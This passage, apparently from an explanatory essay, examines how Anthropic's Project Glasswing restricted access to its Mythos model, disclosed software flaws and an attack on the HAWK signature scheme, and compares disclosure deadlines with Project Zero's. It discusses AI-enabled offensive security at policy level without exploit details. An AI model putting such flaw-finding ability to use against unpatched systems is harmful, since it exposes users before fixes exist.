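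Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic said it did this because other models would soon have the same abilities, perhaps in the hands of people who would not use them safely, and defenders needed to repair their software first. A wider release would have to wait for safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. In May, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards yet, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

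Anthropic was therefore withholding both the flaws and the model. The flaws had a deadline for disclosure, but the model's release depended only on a condition that Anthropic would judge for itself. OpenAI had also given GPT-2 to selected partners first, but they could do little except study it, whereas the Glasswing partners could use their head start to fix flaws in their own products.

The announcement told attackers that an AI system could do this work, which Bostrom would call an idea hazard. But Anthropic could hardly have recruited more than 50 organisations without the news getting out, and if it was right that similar models were coming, attackers would soon have found out anyway.

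For flaws that nobody had fixed yet, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the text of a report. Nobody can practically recover the text from the hash, but anyone who later sees the text can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Anthropic's public ledger at first shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity once the maintainers have the report, and the program's name when the disclosure period ends.

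Taylor had complained that MIRI's leaders did nothing to prove that they had the knowledge they hinted at. A hash partly addresses this complaint because it shows that a particular text existed when the hash was published, though not that the text describes a real flaw.

Anthropic gradually loosened its restrictions. The partners had at first signed confidentiality agreements at their own request, according to an Anthropic spokeswoman quoted by Tech Brew. In May Anthropic let them share their findings with outsiders. Financial regulators had privately pressed for this, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. In October Anthropic opened three levels of access, which also cover newer Mythos models, to any security professional who qualifies. These levels resemble the tiers for the protein design data, but Anthropic runs them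 itself, while Microsoft left access decisions to an outside committee.

### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or website is authentic. Powerful quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break most of the signature schemes now in use, so in 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked cryptographers for more schemes that could resist them. HAWK, one of the candidates, had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

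Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a reduction of about 67 million times. Attacking the larger versions remained impractical.

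Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of its work to the US government and to companies. On 28 July it published all of its work, including code that demonstrates the attack and the full paper, Straznickas and Weis's *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (2026), and announced the result on NIST's public mailing list. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day, The Hacker News (2026) reported. One of them, Leo Ducas, said that HAWK was not completely broken but that a secure version would be too inefficient to compete, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

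Full publication carried little risk because no working system relied on HAWK. Nobody had to install a repair, so the designers needed only enough time to check the result. Secrecy would have been riskier, since NIST might have standardized a weak scheme that the world would then have had to replace. The attack probably would not have stayed secret anyway. Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close, and Leiden University adds that a person reached similar results later that week.

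An attacker who reads the details of a flaw in software already in use can exploit it against anyone who has not installed the fix. A flaw in a cipher that the world depends on would be worse. Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, though the full version remains safe. Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model broke a system in use, and said finding an answer would take academia, government and industry.

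A deadline of 30 or 90 days would make little sense if replacing the cipher took years. In Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison, such a cipher would be closer to the building locks than to ordinary software. But if one model can find the weakness for $100,000, somebody else's model may find it too, so the weakness might not stay secret that long.

### More flaws than repairs

By November 2026 Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and volunteers often maintain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looked at the 7,349 in the public ledger. Only 217 were marked "fixed". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked fixed. Most of the rest were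 duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

The count understates the programme's results. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) counts 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws as repaired, because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whatever its status in the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the dispute, points out that neither figure covers what partners such as Microsoft repaired in their own products, and that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. Even on Anthropic's figures, maintainers had repaired only about one in eight reported flaws.

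Many reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 were not security flaws, 6 were minor ones, and 9 still awaited a verdict. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because there are so many.

When researchers find flaws faster than maintainers fix them, a disclosure deadline can arrive before the fix. The finder must then either publish details that attackers can use to exploit the flaw or let the deadline pass, which teaches maintainers that the next one may not matter. Anthropic mostly let deadlines pass. In June, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted ten undisclosed flaws that were already past the 90-day limit and 168 that would reach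 it within a month. In November Anthropic gave maintainers of software with overdue serious flaws 30 more days before it would publish.

Keeping a flaw secret protects users less than it did, because other people's models find the same flaw. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to its *Expanding Transparency*. In response, Project Zero and Anthropic both shortened their disclosure deadlines in November (Silvanovich, *Policy and Disclosure*, 2026; Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

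| | Anthropic | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, from January 2027 | 90 days now, 60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 |
| If a repair comes early | Usually waits 30 days after the repair before giving full details | Publishes on the original date |
| If there is no repair in time | Publishes, but may allow 14 more days | Publishes, with rare exceptions |

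They disagree about severity. Silvanovich, who works at Project Zero, argues that severity should not change the deadline because it does not change how likely attackers are to find a flaw. But severity does affect how much harm comes from publishing a flaw before it is fixed. She also thinks waiting to publish after a fix gives a false sense of secrecy, since attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the fix almost immediately.

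A made-up example shows when a shorter deadline helps. If attackers have a 2 per cent chance each month of finding a flaw on their own, their chance over three months is about 6 per cent, and there is little hurry. If the monthly chance is 20 per cent, the three-month chance is 49 per cent, and a deadline that gets the flaw repaired in one month cuts the risk by more than half. But if the repair takes two months whatever the finder does, staying silent until then leaves a 36 per cent chance that attackers find the flaw first, while publishing after one month reveals it to all of them before it is repaired.

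Much therefore depends on whether maintainers can work faster. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that they would eventually burn out and give up. Silvanovich replied that volunteers had fixed every flaw her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. But Project Zero holds its reports to a high standard, so this record is weaker evidence about projects that receive dozens of unchecked reports. Software companies also told Project Zero that a tight deadline could make them repair a reported flaw before a more dangerous one, or stop trying to meet deadlines. This is partly why Project Zero is shortening its limit in steps.

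### The charge of favouritism

According to Tech Jacks Solutions, critics objected that the original rules gave information about flaws to a few large technology firms and left smaller businesses without timely protection. Early results partly supported this objection. By late May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and one of the partners, had just issued more than five times its usual number of patches. Comparing the two outcomes, SecurityPal (2026), another security firm, argues that companies with their own engineers gained while volunteers fell behind.

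One of Anthropic's reasons for the restriction was that the partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers can reach. When Microsoft repairs Windows, for example, small businesses that run it are safer too. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and gave $4 million to organisations that support such software. It then relaxed the sharing rules and widened access.

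This is a good answer for people who use the partners' software, but not for the partners' competitors. A small security company competing with Palo Alto Networks had no comparable head start. Anthropic also chose the partners, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, offer its models through their cloud services. A neutral body might well have chosen most of the same organisations, since they run so much of the world's software, but it would have had no commercial stake in the choice. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work.

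### Secrets with and without an end

Under coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw reports it privately to someone who can fix it or reply that it poses no danger, as Stenberg did 19 times. MIRI had nobody in that role for its private research of 2018. The ledger also lets other outsiders check Anthropic's judgement. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Nobody could check MIRI's fears about its own results in this way.

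However, a research idea has no maintainer who can fix it before publication. If MIRI had discovered a way to make AI more capable, it could not have asked anyone for a fix within 90 days, and publishing on a fixed date would only have postponed the harm. Parts of the procedure could still apply to research. Soares could have published a hash of each withheld result in 2018 and released the harmless results after the programme failed. Readers could then have checked that these were the results he had withheld. The hashes would have revealed little more than the number of withheld results.

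Some of Anthropic's own secrecy about flaws has no fixed end either. The deadline starts only when a report reaches the maintainers, and Anthropic says it lacks the staff to report many of the flaws it has confirmed. It also agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending them many reports, which spares them work but leaves more flaws without a deadline. In June Garrity estimated that, at the pace so far, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through the possible flaws it had already found. Maintainers whose programs came last would not know about the flaws in the meantime.
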